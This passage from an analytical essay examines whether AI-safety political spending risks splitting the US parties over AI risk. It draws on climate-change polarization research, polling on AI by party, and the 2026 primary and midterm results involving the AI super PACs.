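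This is good evidence that many conservatives learned to doubt climate change from political debate. The 1990s result is particularly hard to explain if conservatives were bound to reject the science because they dislike regulation, since attentive conservatives would have known that regulation might follow.

Tesler's experiment concerned cues from Republicans. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that cues from Democrats did more to increase climate skepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of skepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They used software to measure how often news coverage carried cues from each party, along with other possible causes of skepticism. Skepticism, including among Republicans, followed cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Merkley and Stecula call this a backlash, in which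 Republican voters turned against warnings about the climate when Democrats became the most prominent people giving them.

The long series of polls makes this better evidence than a single survey, but it is still only 56 quarters or 29 years of data. Democrats appear in climate news most often when they are trying to pass a bill, as in 2009 and 2010, when Congress nearly capped greenhouse gas emissions during a deep recession. Republicans could have been reacting to the bill or worrying about jobs, and a series of national averages can only partly separate those reactions from dislike of Democrats.

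Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment that varied the party cues given to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They take the two parts of their study together as evidence that people respond to cues from the party they oppose. An experiment can show cause in a way old polls can't. But Americans had already been arguing about the climate for two decades by then, so the participants' reactions may differ from those of Republicans who first heard Gore in 1992.

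A single party cue probably has little effect. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views, so one endorsement or one season of advertising is unlikely to turn a party's voters against a cause. This may be consistent with the research on climate, because those voters heard the same cues for years.

In *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026) compared politicians and citizens in eight countries and found that the politicians were more divided over climate change. We would expect this if politicians led and voters only partly followed, but data from a single point in time can't show which group moved first.

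### What the oil money bought

Oil and gas companies have always had a reason to fund opponents of climate policy, and their contributions have shifted further toward Republicans. Republicans received 63% of the industry's contributions in 1990 and 88% in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *Study Finds Statistical Correlation Between Voting Records & Campaign Cash* (2020). In the presidential race, the industry had given $7.37 million to Trump and $635,000 to Biden by early 2024, a ratio of nearly twelve to one, Dlouhy (2024) reported in Fortune.

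These figures can't show whether the money made Republicans oppose climate policy or rewarded them for opposing it. In *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, the source of the 1990 and 2018 figures, Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020) tested for both effects. They matched contributions to members of Congress with their League of Conservation Voters scores over 14 pairs of consecutive elections, to see whether votes in one cycle predicted money in the next and whether money in one cycle predicted votes in the next.

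Members' votes predicted how much money they received from the industry in 13 of the 14 comparisons. On average, a member whose score was 10 points lower received $1,700 more in the following cycle. Money predicted votes in only two comparisons, and on average an extra $10,000 went with only about a tenth of a percentage point more votes against the environment. The companies seem to have mostly given money to politicians who already agreed with them, much as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying predicts.

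The method covers only members who stayed in office, so it misses any money that helped a climate skeptic win a first election or scared a moderate into retiring. It counts contributions to candidates but not super PAC spending. And because some members are greener than others throughout their careers, this kind of analysis can fail to separate lasting differences between members from changes over time. Still, if oil money had been turning many undecided legislators against the environment, 28 years of records should show some sign of it.

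In *Red, Green, and Blue* (2019), Karol argues that interest groups and parties change each other. According to the Niskanen Center, which published his earlier paper, he holds that politicians' partisan stances prompted their allies and voters to take more extreme positions. Environmental groups now give overwhelmingly to Democrats, and fossil fuel producers increasingly give to Republicans. USC Dornsife notes that once the parties had divided, oil companies could also concentrate their money on Republican and swing states. *Economic Interests, Partisan Politics, and Environmental Polarization* builds a formal model in which new interest groups join existing parties, and compares it with congressional votes from 1971 to 2016. The paper confirms that the parties started out close together and moved apart over time.

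Industry money may have mattered more outside campaigns. *The ideological divide and climate change opinion* puts the Koch brothers' gifts to groups that deny global warming at at least $48 million, half of it since 2005. Money like this pays for books, press releases and expert witnesses, whose claims politicians can repeat. After Republicans took Congress in 1994, committees invited roughly as many climate skeptics as mainstream climate scientists to testify, and newspapers began to cover climate change as an open scientific debate. An oil company that wanted voters to doubt the science would probably have achieved more by funding a think tank than by funding a candidate.

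Neither line of research separates the effect of spending from the effect of politicians' cues. Merkley and Stecula measured what politicians said in the news, and Goldberg and colleagues measured contributions and votes in Congress. To isolate the effect of campaign money on public opinion, a study would need to compare similar voters who heard the same national debate but saw different amounts of climate-funded advertising, such as those on either side of a television market boundary.

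### Tom Steyer's $74 million

The closest precedent for the safety side's super PACs is probably Tom Steyer, a Californian who made a fortune running a hedge fund and founded NextGen Climate. The Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer gets little payoff for millions spent on green issues* (2014) put his spending on the 2014 midterms at $74 million, most of it his own money. That is about as much as Transformer's tracker shows for AI super PACs on both sides in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. The Los Angeles Times' *Tom Steyer was biggest of mega-donors, analysis shows* (2014) put him far ahead of the Republicans Sheldon Adelson, at $13.2 million, and David Koch, at $6.2 million, though those figures leave out non-profits that don't reveal their donors. The League of Conservation Voters spent another $30 million.

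Steyer's candidates won three of seven major races, according to The New Republic's *Tom Steyer*, and Republicans took the Senate. Pollsters doubted that climate change had mattered even in the races his candidates won. Terry Madonna, who ran a poll in Pennsylvania, said Steyer had no effect on the governor's race there and that climate change never came up. One reason is that many of Steyer's ads were about other issues. In Colorado, they attacked the Republican Senate candidate over abortion, and a local pollster thought they had probably hurt the Democrat.

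Steyer could hardly have caused the party divide, which was already very wide. *Green groups spent millions on the midterms. What did it get them?* reports that in exit polls on the day his candidates lost, 70% of Democrats called climate change a serious problem and 84% of Republicans said it wasn't. He might have made the divide worse. The same article cites Philip Bump of the Washington Post, who found that in all but one of Steyer's big national campaigns, the candidate he opposed did better after Steyer got involved. But Republicans were gaining almost everywhere that year, so this is very weak evidence of a backlash.

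There was also some evidence that the pressure worked. Several Republican candidates stopped denying climate change outright and began saying they weren't scientists. Michael Brune, who led the Sierra Club, gave Steyer's money some of the credit, though he was not a neutral judge. Ferguson (2014) argued in *For Big Spenders, Short-Term Losses Mask Long-Term Influence* that Steyer had gained lasting political influence even though most of his candidates lost.

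That influence was with Democrats. Steyer later funded a campaign to impeach Trump and then ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. By then, Republicans could see that the country's most prominent climate donor was a committed opponent of their party, which is the kind of cue that Merkley and Stecula think does harm. Steyer's early strategy was at least consistent with a long view. Chris Lehane, his chief political strategist in 2014 (who later worked for OpenAI), called it a "multi-cycle effort" and said that social change isn't like switching on a light bulb.

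### How well the comparison fits AI

If advanced AI is dangerous, the harm would fall on nearly everyone, while the cost of strict rules would fall on a few companies with plenty of money to fight them. AI could therefore provoke a clash of interests like the one over fossil fuels, whoever the safety side's allies are. That may not have happened yet because the laws passed so far, such as California's SB 53, are cheap to obey. A mandatory pause in development would cost the companies far more, and bipartisan support for transparency might not extend to it, just as the votes of 1990 didn't lead to support for the Kyoto Protocol.

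The AI industry is more divided than the oil industry was in 1990. Anthropic funds one political network and OpenAI's president funds an opposing one, which makes it harder for either party to become the party of the whole industry. But the oil industry later divided too. Some members of the Global Climate Coalition came to accept climate science, and the coalition closed in 2001, yet the gap between the parties on climate change kept growing for another two decades. By then, politicians and voters no longer relied on the companies to decide which side to take.

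Unlike the climate debate after the 1990s, the AI debate includes a sizable group of conservatives who dislike the companies involved. Populist Republicans distrust big technology firms for their own reasons, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has sponsored legislation on AI risks with a Democrat. The safety side therefore already has politicians who could give cues to Republican voters, though current polling would have to show whether voters are starting to divide by party anyway.

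AI could divide the parties faster or more slowly than climate change did. The partisan gap on Gallup's climate question took more than 20 years to grow from 15 points to over 50. Today's parties are more uniform than those of 1990 and, as Guber says, disagree about nearly everything, so a new issue might divide them much faster. But people meet AI at work and in their children's schools, and can form opinions about it without relying on politicians. Tesler's comparison with evolution suggests that beliefs with roots outside politics are harder for politicians to change. If so, worries about jobs and children are better protected from partisan influence than belief in AI catastrophe, a subject as remote and technical as climate change was in the 1980s.

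The timing of the money also differs. Steyer started spending when nearly everyone had picked a side, so his failure to change much is weak evidence about what happens when donors arrive early. Heninger thought in 2024 that the AI safety movement resembled environmentalism in the 1960s or climate campaigning in the 1980s, with most of the public still unsure. By the 2026 midterms it looked more like environmentalism in 1992, when the Sierra Club and other groups stopped keeping their distance from party politics. The candidates those groups endorsed won, and it still isn't clear that getting involved was a mistake.

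The climate research gives the safety side more reason to worry about who delivers its message than about how much it spends. A health care ad that never mentions AI gives voters no cue about AI, whoever paid for it, but a prominent Democrat who makes AI safety a signature issue gives them a strong one, even without super PAC money. Public First has tried to avoid linking AI safety to one party by funding both. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. If Merkley and Stecula are right, the more they succeed, the more Republican voters will doubt that the industry poses a threat.

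## Is concern about AI risk dividing by party?

Americans have started to divide by party over AI, though far less than they have over climate change. In 2023 conservatives worried slightly more than liberals about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 liberals worried much more, although majorities of both parties still wanted more regulation. The parties' views began to shift before the big AI super PACs existed, so safety-side spending didn't start the division. The polls so far don't show that this spending made the division worse.

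Polls about AI measure worry about catastrophe, support for regulation, opinions of AI companies, and trust in the parties, and these attitudes can vary independently. A voter can fear that AI will cause extinction and still dislike government rules, or trust Democrats on AI only because they trust Democrats on everything.

### Worry about catastrophe

The best evidence of change comes from YouGov. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

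This differs from the climate story, in which many Republicans became more skeptical as Democrats took up the cause. Conservatives haven't turned against the idea of AI catastrophe. They just haven't joined the liberals' rise. That is only partly reassuring, because three years of rapid AI progress might have worried conservatives too if nothing had held them back. (Ideology also isn't quite the same as party.)

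Surveys find very different gaps between the parties depending on how much worry they ask about. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks were very serious. Most people in both parties see some risk, so asking only whether AI is at least somewhat risky hides the difference in how strongly they feel.

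Wording also explains why national polls on AI catastrophe produce such different totals. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a Politico poll from September 2026, after a burst of warnings from inside the industry, in which 63% of Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Two weeks later, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a June survey in which only 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. People can worry about something they consider improbable. Just 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their top two issues, so many of them probably don't hold these opinions strongly and might change them if their party told them to.

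On Pew's longer-running question about everyday life, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in late 2021, 52% in the summer of 2023, and 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Although the total was the same in 2023 and 2026, the parties had moved in opposite directions. Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats, but their concern fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025 while Democrats' concern rose, leaving both at about half. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans more anxious than hopeful. The two surveys asked different questions, but their results suggest that Democrats became the more worried party after the middle of 2025.

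### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Navigator's October poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation.

The party gap is 22 points in one poll and 13 in the other. The difference is probably partly because Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, which in 2026 meant judging a Republican administration. A Republican who would welcome more rules might still not want to say that Donald Trump had done too little.

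Some of these pollsters have political aims. Navigator is a progressive project that advises Democrats on how to talk about issues. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled ten House districts and eight states early in 2026 and announced in *New Polling* (2026) that battleground voters wanted guardrails. Advocates can use good samples, but they choose the questions and decide which answers to publicize. The evidence for broad support doesn't depend on their polls, though. Quinnipiac found that 86% of adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Rasmussen Reports, whose results often lean Republican, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that 64% of likely voters wanted government regulation.

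People are much less sure about preemption, the main goal of the industry-side super PACs. When YouGov (2026) asked in the spring whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, 31% were in favor, 40% were opposed and 30% didn't know. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation and only 15% wanted the states to. Many voters evidently want federal rules but don't want Washington to stop the states from acting, and politicians could still influence many of them.

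### Opinions of AI companies

Republicans have grown warmer toward AI companies than Democrats have. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May on the Axios Harris rankings, which measure the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also scored higher among Republicans. The newspaper concluded that Democrats have "almost no favorable view of such companies," a much stronger claim than a 12-point gap can support.

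Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of only one point. It is the safety side's best-known funder, so if political spending quickly made a company look partisan, the effect should show up in its score. The small gap is evidence against a large partisan penalty by spring 2026, but it doesn't show much more. The rankings hadn't included Anthropic before, so there is no earlier score for comparison. They came out three months after its first gift to Public First Action and before most of the campaign. They also measure a company's general reputation, which depends on its products as well as on whether people believe its warnings.

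A small gap could also come from two larger effects that cancel out. Earlier in the year, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That dispute probably lowered some Republicans' opinion of Anthropic while Republicans were coming to view the rest of the industry more favorably.

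Most Americans of any party don't trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. When Navigator asked people to pick the three groups they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts and 21% included AI companies. Independent experts therefore have much more public trust to lose from campaign spending than AI executives do.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

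Polls on this question seem to contradict one another. In March, The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News survey in which most voters thought neither party was better on AI. Fox News (2026) found a narrow Democratic lead in April. By late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) showed Democrats well ahead.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
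|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61%, mostly "neither" or "about the same" |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29%, no difference or no opinion |

Much of the disagreement between the polls comes from the answers they offered. NBC let voters say that neither party was good on AI, and a third of them did. Nearly all of Fox's voters chose a party, which suggests that the poll did little to encourage any other answer. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of respondents agreed with neither party on AI policy, though some of them would surely have picked one if pressed.

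Voters probably did move somewhat toward Democrats as well, since Rasmussen also reported a significant Democratic advantage in September. But that shift may have had little to do with AI. Quinnipiac's voters preferred Democrats on AI by 13 points and a Democratic House by 12, so many of them may just have been unhappy with Republicans. Only 71% named a party on AI, the lowest share for any of the seven issues in the poll.

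An earlier Annenberg survey, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have, the smallest gap for any issue tested. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, called the relative lack of polarization "particularly striking." The 65-point gap is strikingly small next to those on immigration and inflation, which were about ten points wider, but it also shows how readily people answer along party lines when a question names two politicians.

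### How state legislators divided

Legislators had begun to disagree about the details of AI rules before most voters had thought about such rules. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. About 65% of Democrats and Republicans combined thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose to describe AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern rather than as easy to address.

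Democrats and Republicans agreed less about methods. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's AI expertise.

The researchers then studied four state laws. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. When other legislators objected, the supporters talked about transparency instead, and the amended bill passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, helped to write the bill. In Illinois, members of both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an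 amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.

In 2021, Colorado passed a law on discrimination in insurance pricing by a party-line vote. Insurers testified against it, civil rights and consumer groups testified for it, and no academics appeared. The next year the state restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, arguably a tougher kind of law. Six academics supported that bill, the industry was poorly organized, and some Republicans voted for it.

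From these cases Jacobson and colleagues propose four triggers of polarization:

- how people define the problem;
- which policy tool they choose;
- who speaks for and against the bill;
- which existing area of policy they attach it to.

"Subsystem shopping" means looking for a friendlier policy area. Supporters of Colorado's bill did this by combining schools with policing, so that the bill wasn't only about criminal justice.

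The evidence is thin. About 2% of the legislators replied, the researchers looked only at bills that passed, and none of the four laws, which all predate ChatGPT, concerned catastrophe. Still, the triggers are useful for thinking about catastrophic-risk warnings, which describe a new problem that neither party is identified with. The remedies are more divisive because they include strict rules, such as a power to block a company's next model, and Jacobson and colleagues found that agreement often held only while the rules were mild.

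Campaign spending mainly affects who speaks for the issue. Jacobson and colleagues mention tech executives among the advocates whose party ties can provoke opposition, and they suggest that credible academics can hold a bipartisan coalition together. A movement that becomes known for its donors could lose some of the academics' help in doing this, especially if they start to look like part of the campaign.

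### Did the spending move opinion?

By Pew's June 2025 survey, general concern about AI had already fallen among Republicans and risen among Democrats. Leading the Future launched two months later, and Public First launched after that, so neither network's ads can explain the change.

The spending could still have widened the gap later. Annenberg's two surveys are the best test because they put the same questions to roughly 1,300 people in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Of those people, 1,241 answered both times. Both AI networks spent heavily on primaries between the two surveys.

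| Opinion | Feb.–March: Democrats / Republicans | June–July: Democrats / Republicans | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% / 53% | 80% / 58% | 24 to 22 points |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% / 38% | 41% / 36% | 7 to 5 points |
| Opposed to new data centers nearby | 57% / 39% | 69% / 54% | 18 to 15 points |

None of the gaps grew, but a survey of this size could miss a change of several points, and this one ended well before the fall campaign. National polls are also a poor way to detect the effect of ads that ran in a limited number of races and mostly weren't about AI.

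Signals from the president probably explain more of the change. Republicans were the more concerned party under Joe Biden, and the gap closed around the time Trump returned to office and made AI growth a priority. In a 2025 Pew survey that The Washington Times cites, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Voters may have answered partly according to who was in the White House. If so, a Democratic president could partly reverse the pattern.

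The parties also differ on jobs. In Annenberg's first survey, half of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. But YouGov found that workers' concern about losing work to AI stayed at about 35% between 2023 and 2025, so job worries don't easily explain why Democrats became more worried during those years. Opinion on data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, changed the most in Annenberg's data, with opposition growing in both parties.

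Competition with China seems to matter less. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life, and on China the parties were only seven points apart, with 47% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expecting harm. The gap was widest on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm. These environmental views may come from the older argument over climate change, which would fit the idea that an issue divides people in the same way as the policy area they associate it with.

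### Whose champions get elected

Spending by the safety side could divide the parties more slowly, by changing which politicians speak for the issue. Suppose a network backs 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans in close races. In a year that favors Democrats, 70% of those Democrats might win, but only 30% of the Republicans. Congress would then gain 14 Democratic advocates and six Republican ones, even though the donors treated both parties alike.

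Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. The majority party chairs the committees and decides which bills get hearings, so its advocates on AI risk will be more visible than the minority's. Republican voters who hear about AI catastrophe mainly from Democrats may start to doubt the risk, as many did with climate change, and they won't know that the donors also backed Republicans who lost.

How much donors are to blame for the party imbalance depends on what would have happened without their money. If the same Democrats would have won and taken up AI anyway, the election caused the imbalance. In the example, the network's money may have reduced it by helping six Republicans who would otherwise have lost or ignored the subject. The spending makes the imbalance worse only if it adds more Democratic champions than Republican ones, or makes the Democrats more outspoken. The outcome also depends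 partly on which races donors choose, because a Republican who wins a primary in a safe seat will usually survive a bad year for the party.

### Would attention have divided the parties anyway?

Some people who follow AI politics think that American issues become partisan almost by default once enough voters care about them, because each party looks for a way to stand out, journalists cover the issue as a contest, and questions about regulating companies fit easily into the old argument about the size of government. On this view, AI avoided partisanship only while few voters cared about it, and more now do. The share of Americans in Navigator's polls who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October.

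Levendusky is more hopeful and thinks either party could gain by convincing voters that it has the right approach. If most voters in both parties want regulation, a party that opposes it should lose support. This argument is reasonable, but climate change is a reason not to rely on it, since the parties divided over that issue even though large majorities of both had once agreed about the environment.

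Still, attention doesn't always divide people. Opposition to data centers grew by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in four months. Colorado's second AI law was less partisan than its first, though few voters were watching either. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early cooperation to advocates' choices and think it may erode unless people work to preserve it. Their view seems to fit the evidence better than the claim that division is inevitable, although no one has yet tested such choices on an issue as prominent as AI became in the fall of 2026.

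Even if the attention theory is right, campaign donors may still be partly responsible for the division. A House primary that attracts as much AI money as Alex Bores's did makes news and leads reporters and politicians to treat AI as an election issue. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years also needs votes from both parties in that time, and would lose a great deal if spending brought the division forward from 2035 to 2027, even if it was inevitable.

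## What did the 2026 elections show about AI money?

In the one primary where both AI networks spent heavily, the industry side's attacks seem to have helped their target, though he still lost. In November, a Democratic wave decided most of the close races regardless of which AI group had spent in them, so the results are weak evidence that voters punished industry money or rewarded the safety side's. The campaign offers better evidence of how politicians and reporters described the safety-side donors. Many treated them as one side in a fight between AI companies.

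### The ads against Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides the seat. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, ran for it when Jerry Nadler retired. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI transparency law, which according to Newsday (2026) covers "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people.

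Leading the Future began running attack ads against Bores in December 2025, six months before the vote. Bores didn't place his first ad until May 11, according to a Verge article carried by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), and by then he was a front-runner in a field of eight. Nathan Calvin of Encode says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks.

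Bores and his supporters made the attacks part of his appeal. One supportive ad featured a robotic voice calling itself an AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors" and built to destroy Bores. Other ads accused right-wing billionaires of trying to buy the seat. In a campaign video quoted in an article excerpted by the link blogger skybrian, Bores called the race the first in the country to depend on the question "can we regulate AI at all?" Fortune (2026) wrote in early June that the spending seemed to have helped his campaign.

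The backlash is a plausible explanation for Bores's rise, but Calvin had an interest in promoting that explanation. Some voters may instead have moved toward Bores simply because they kept seeing ads that praised him. Safety-side groups started advertising for him in February and eventually spent more than twice as much as his attackers.

Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won by 39.1% to 35.0%, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which puts the spending at $8.15 million against Bores and $19.26 million for him. Other reports give smaller pro-Bores totals because they count only the Public First network. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports roughly $13 million, and Stan about $15 million. The larger total appears to include allies such as You Can Push Back, the super PAC of the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. Besides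 the AI donors' spending, Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher.

Leading the Future defeated its chief target, Bores, but gained very little. It had endorsed none of his rivals, and Gizmodo suggests this was because they didn't share its views on regulation either. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers. When Axios asked about Bores's defeat, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto talked about backing supporters of a national AI framework rather than celebrating.

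The result was awkward for Public First too. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress, thought the network wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation. Public First's chair, Brad Carson, had prepared for a loss by arguing in NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* that even a very narrow defeat would prove support for regulating AI. He also told Newsday that Lasher was very good on AI and said, "We win either way." He may have been right about Lasher, but if any result would have counted as a win, we can't learn much from this one about whether the spending worked.

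It is also weak evidence of whether voters believed warnings of catastrophe. A Manhattan Democrat could have voted for Bores because Trump's donors disliked him, without considering whether AI might kill anyone.

### Whose money counted as AI money?

Each side accused the other of trying to buy the seat. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, ran an ad during a televised debate calling Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Vlasto said Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Vlasto's donors had business interests too, but the accusation caught on with people who had no ties to his group. Jack Schlossberg, a rival candidate, told Bores he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." When Lasher rebuffed both companies on the night he won, he spoke of protecting "our kids, our jobs, our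 environment" and didn't mention catastrophe.

Carson objected to the idea that Public First was Anthropic's tool. He said it had raised $30 million from non-governmental organizations before Anthropic gave its first $20 million, and he described the contest as one between two philosophical movements, both with wealthy supporters. Bores made a similar argument, pointing to the teachers, tech workers and safety advocates on his side. Larsen said he had joined in because OpenAI had threatened to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. That may well be true, but Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic, so his explanation was unlikely to satisfy anyone who already suspected a business motive.

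The press mostly identified the two networks by company. Rogelberg's (2026) headline was *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* described an "OpenAI-affiliated" PAC and an "Anthropic-affiliated" one, and mentioned the cynical view that they were fighting over which companies would get to influence the law. Both labels were misleading, because OpenAI's president gave his own money and Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections.

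Some writers did treat the safety side differently. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) contrasts "AI industry PACs" with "safety PACs," as one might expect from a journalist who specializes in AI policy. Sledge, writing for the Intercept, groups the two networks together as an industry trying to act as kingmaker, though he notes that Public First wants tighter rules. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists Public First's losing bets among the industry's failures and calls the backers of one of its winners the self-described "AI safety" faction of AI money.

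White is gentler with Guardrails Alliance, repeating its description of itself as a group of workers and activists pushing for stronger rules, although some of its money comes from tech workers. A group that takes some tech money can apparently avoid the label if it also has donors from outside the industry and spends its money attacking the industry's allies.

Schlossberg and Lasher talked as though the money on both sides came from self-interest, the assumption under which spending reduced credibility in the Bayesian example. But they were competing with Bores and had reason to make his supporters look bad, so they may not have believed it. Another Verge article, carried by thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), raised the question of whether corporate influence is a political liability even when it comes from the "good guys" of AI, but nobody seems to have asked the district's voters.

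### The November results

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, and by Gage's count they flipped more than 40 House seats. *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026) puts outside spending on congressional races at $3.69 billion. AI money made up only about 2% of that, so it can't have caused a swing that large.

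Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage counts. It spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Hashim calls this the only competitive race the group entered, presumably because it spent much less on the other two. The group spent $590,428 supporting Aaron Flint in Montana, according to Stan, and $509,000 supporting Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, which White records as primary spending. Most of the winning candidates it backed held safe seats. Alliance for a Better Future, an allied conservative group, backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and they all lost.

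The Democrats Public First backed won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Gage names four winning Democrats: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that would have set the first state rules for advanced AI, so the network helped send a well-known advocate of AI regulation to Congress. But he ran in San Francisco, where a Republican had no chance.

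Every candidate that the AI populists targeted in the general election lost. Tomorrow Together targeted six candidates and Guardrails Alliance targeted five, which gives the "11 for 11" record in Gage's guide. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers ten people, nine of them Republicans.

The table lists some of the races that are most useful for judging the networks' records.

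| Race | What the AI groups did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future backed Darline Graham (R) | Annie Andrews (D) won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance opposed her in the general election | Don Davis (D) won |
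| Florida 25th | Leading the Future backed Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First backed Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First backed Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts beat an independent |
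| California 34th | Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

### Why the win rates are weak evidence

The effect of AI money on the 2026 races is hard to isolate because there was no control group and a strong national swing affected nearly every race. Before the election, Katie Harbath, a consultant who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told Michigan Public that the spending was "a real experiment" in whether such money could sway races.

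The Florida race shows the problem most clearly. The two networks supported opposing candidates, and the industry side won, though it lost nearly everywhere else that year. That would be odd if AI money or voters' feelings about it had decided the race. It makes sense if voters were mainly choosing a party, since the industry network, Leading the Future, supported the Democrat. Every Republican in the table who faced a Democrat lost, regardless of which network, if any, supported them. In Alabama, the Democrat won even though legislators had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

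The populists' perfect record is less impressive for the same reason. If each of their nine Republican targets had an 85% chance of losing without any ads from these groups, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time. In an evenly balanced year, with each at 50%, all nine would lose about 0.2% of the time. The races weren't independent, because a wave that beats one vulnerable Republican tends to beat the others, so a clean sweep was even more likely. Husted's defeat is also hard to credit to AI groups when crypto donors had spent more than $64 million on his side and Democrats were winning Senate seats in Kansas and Texas.

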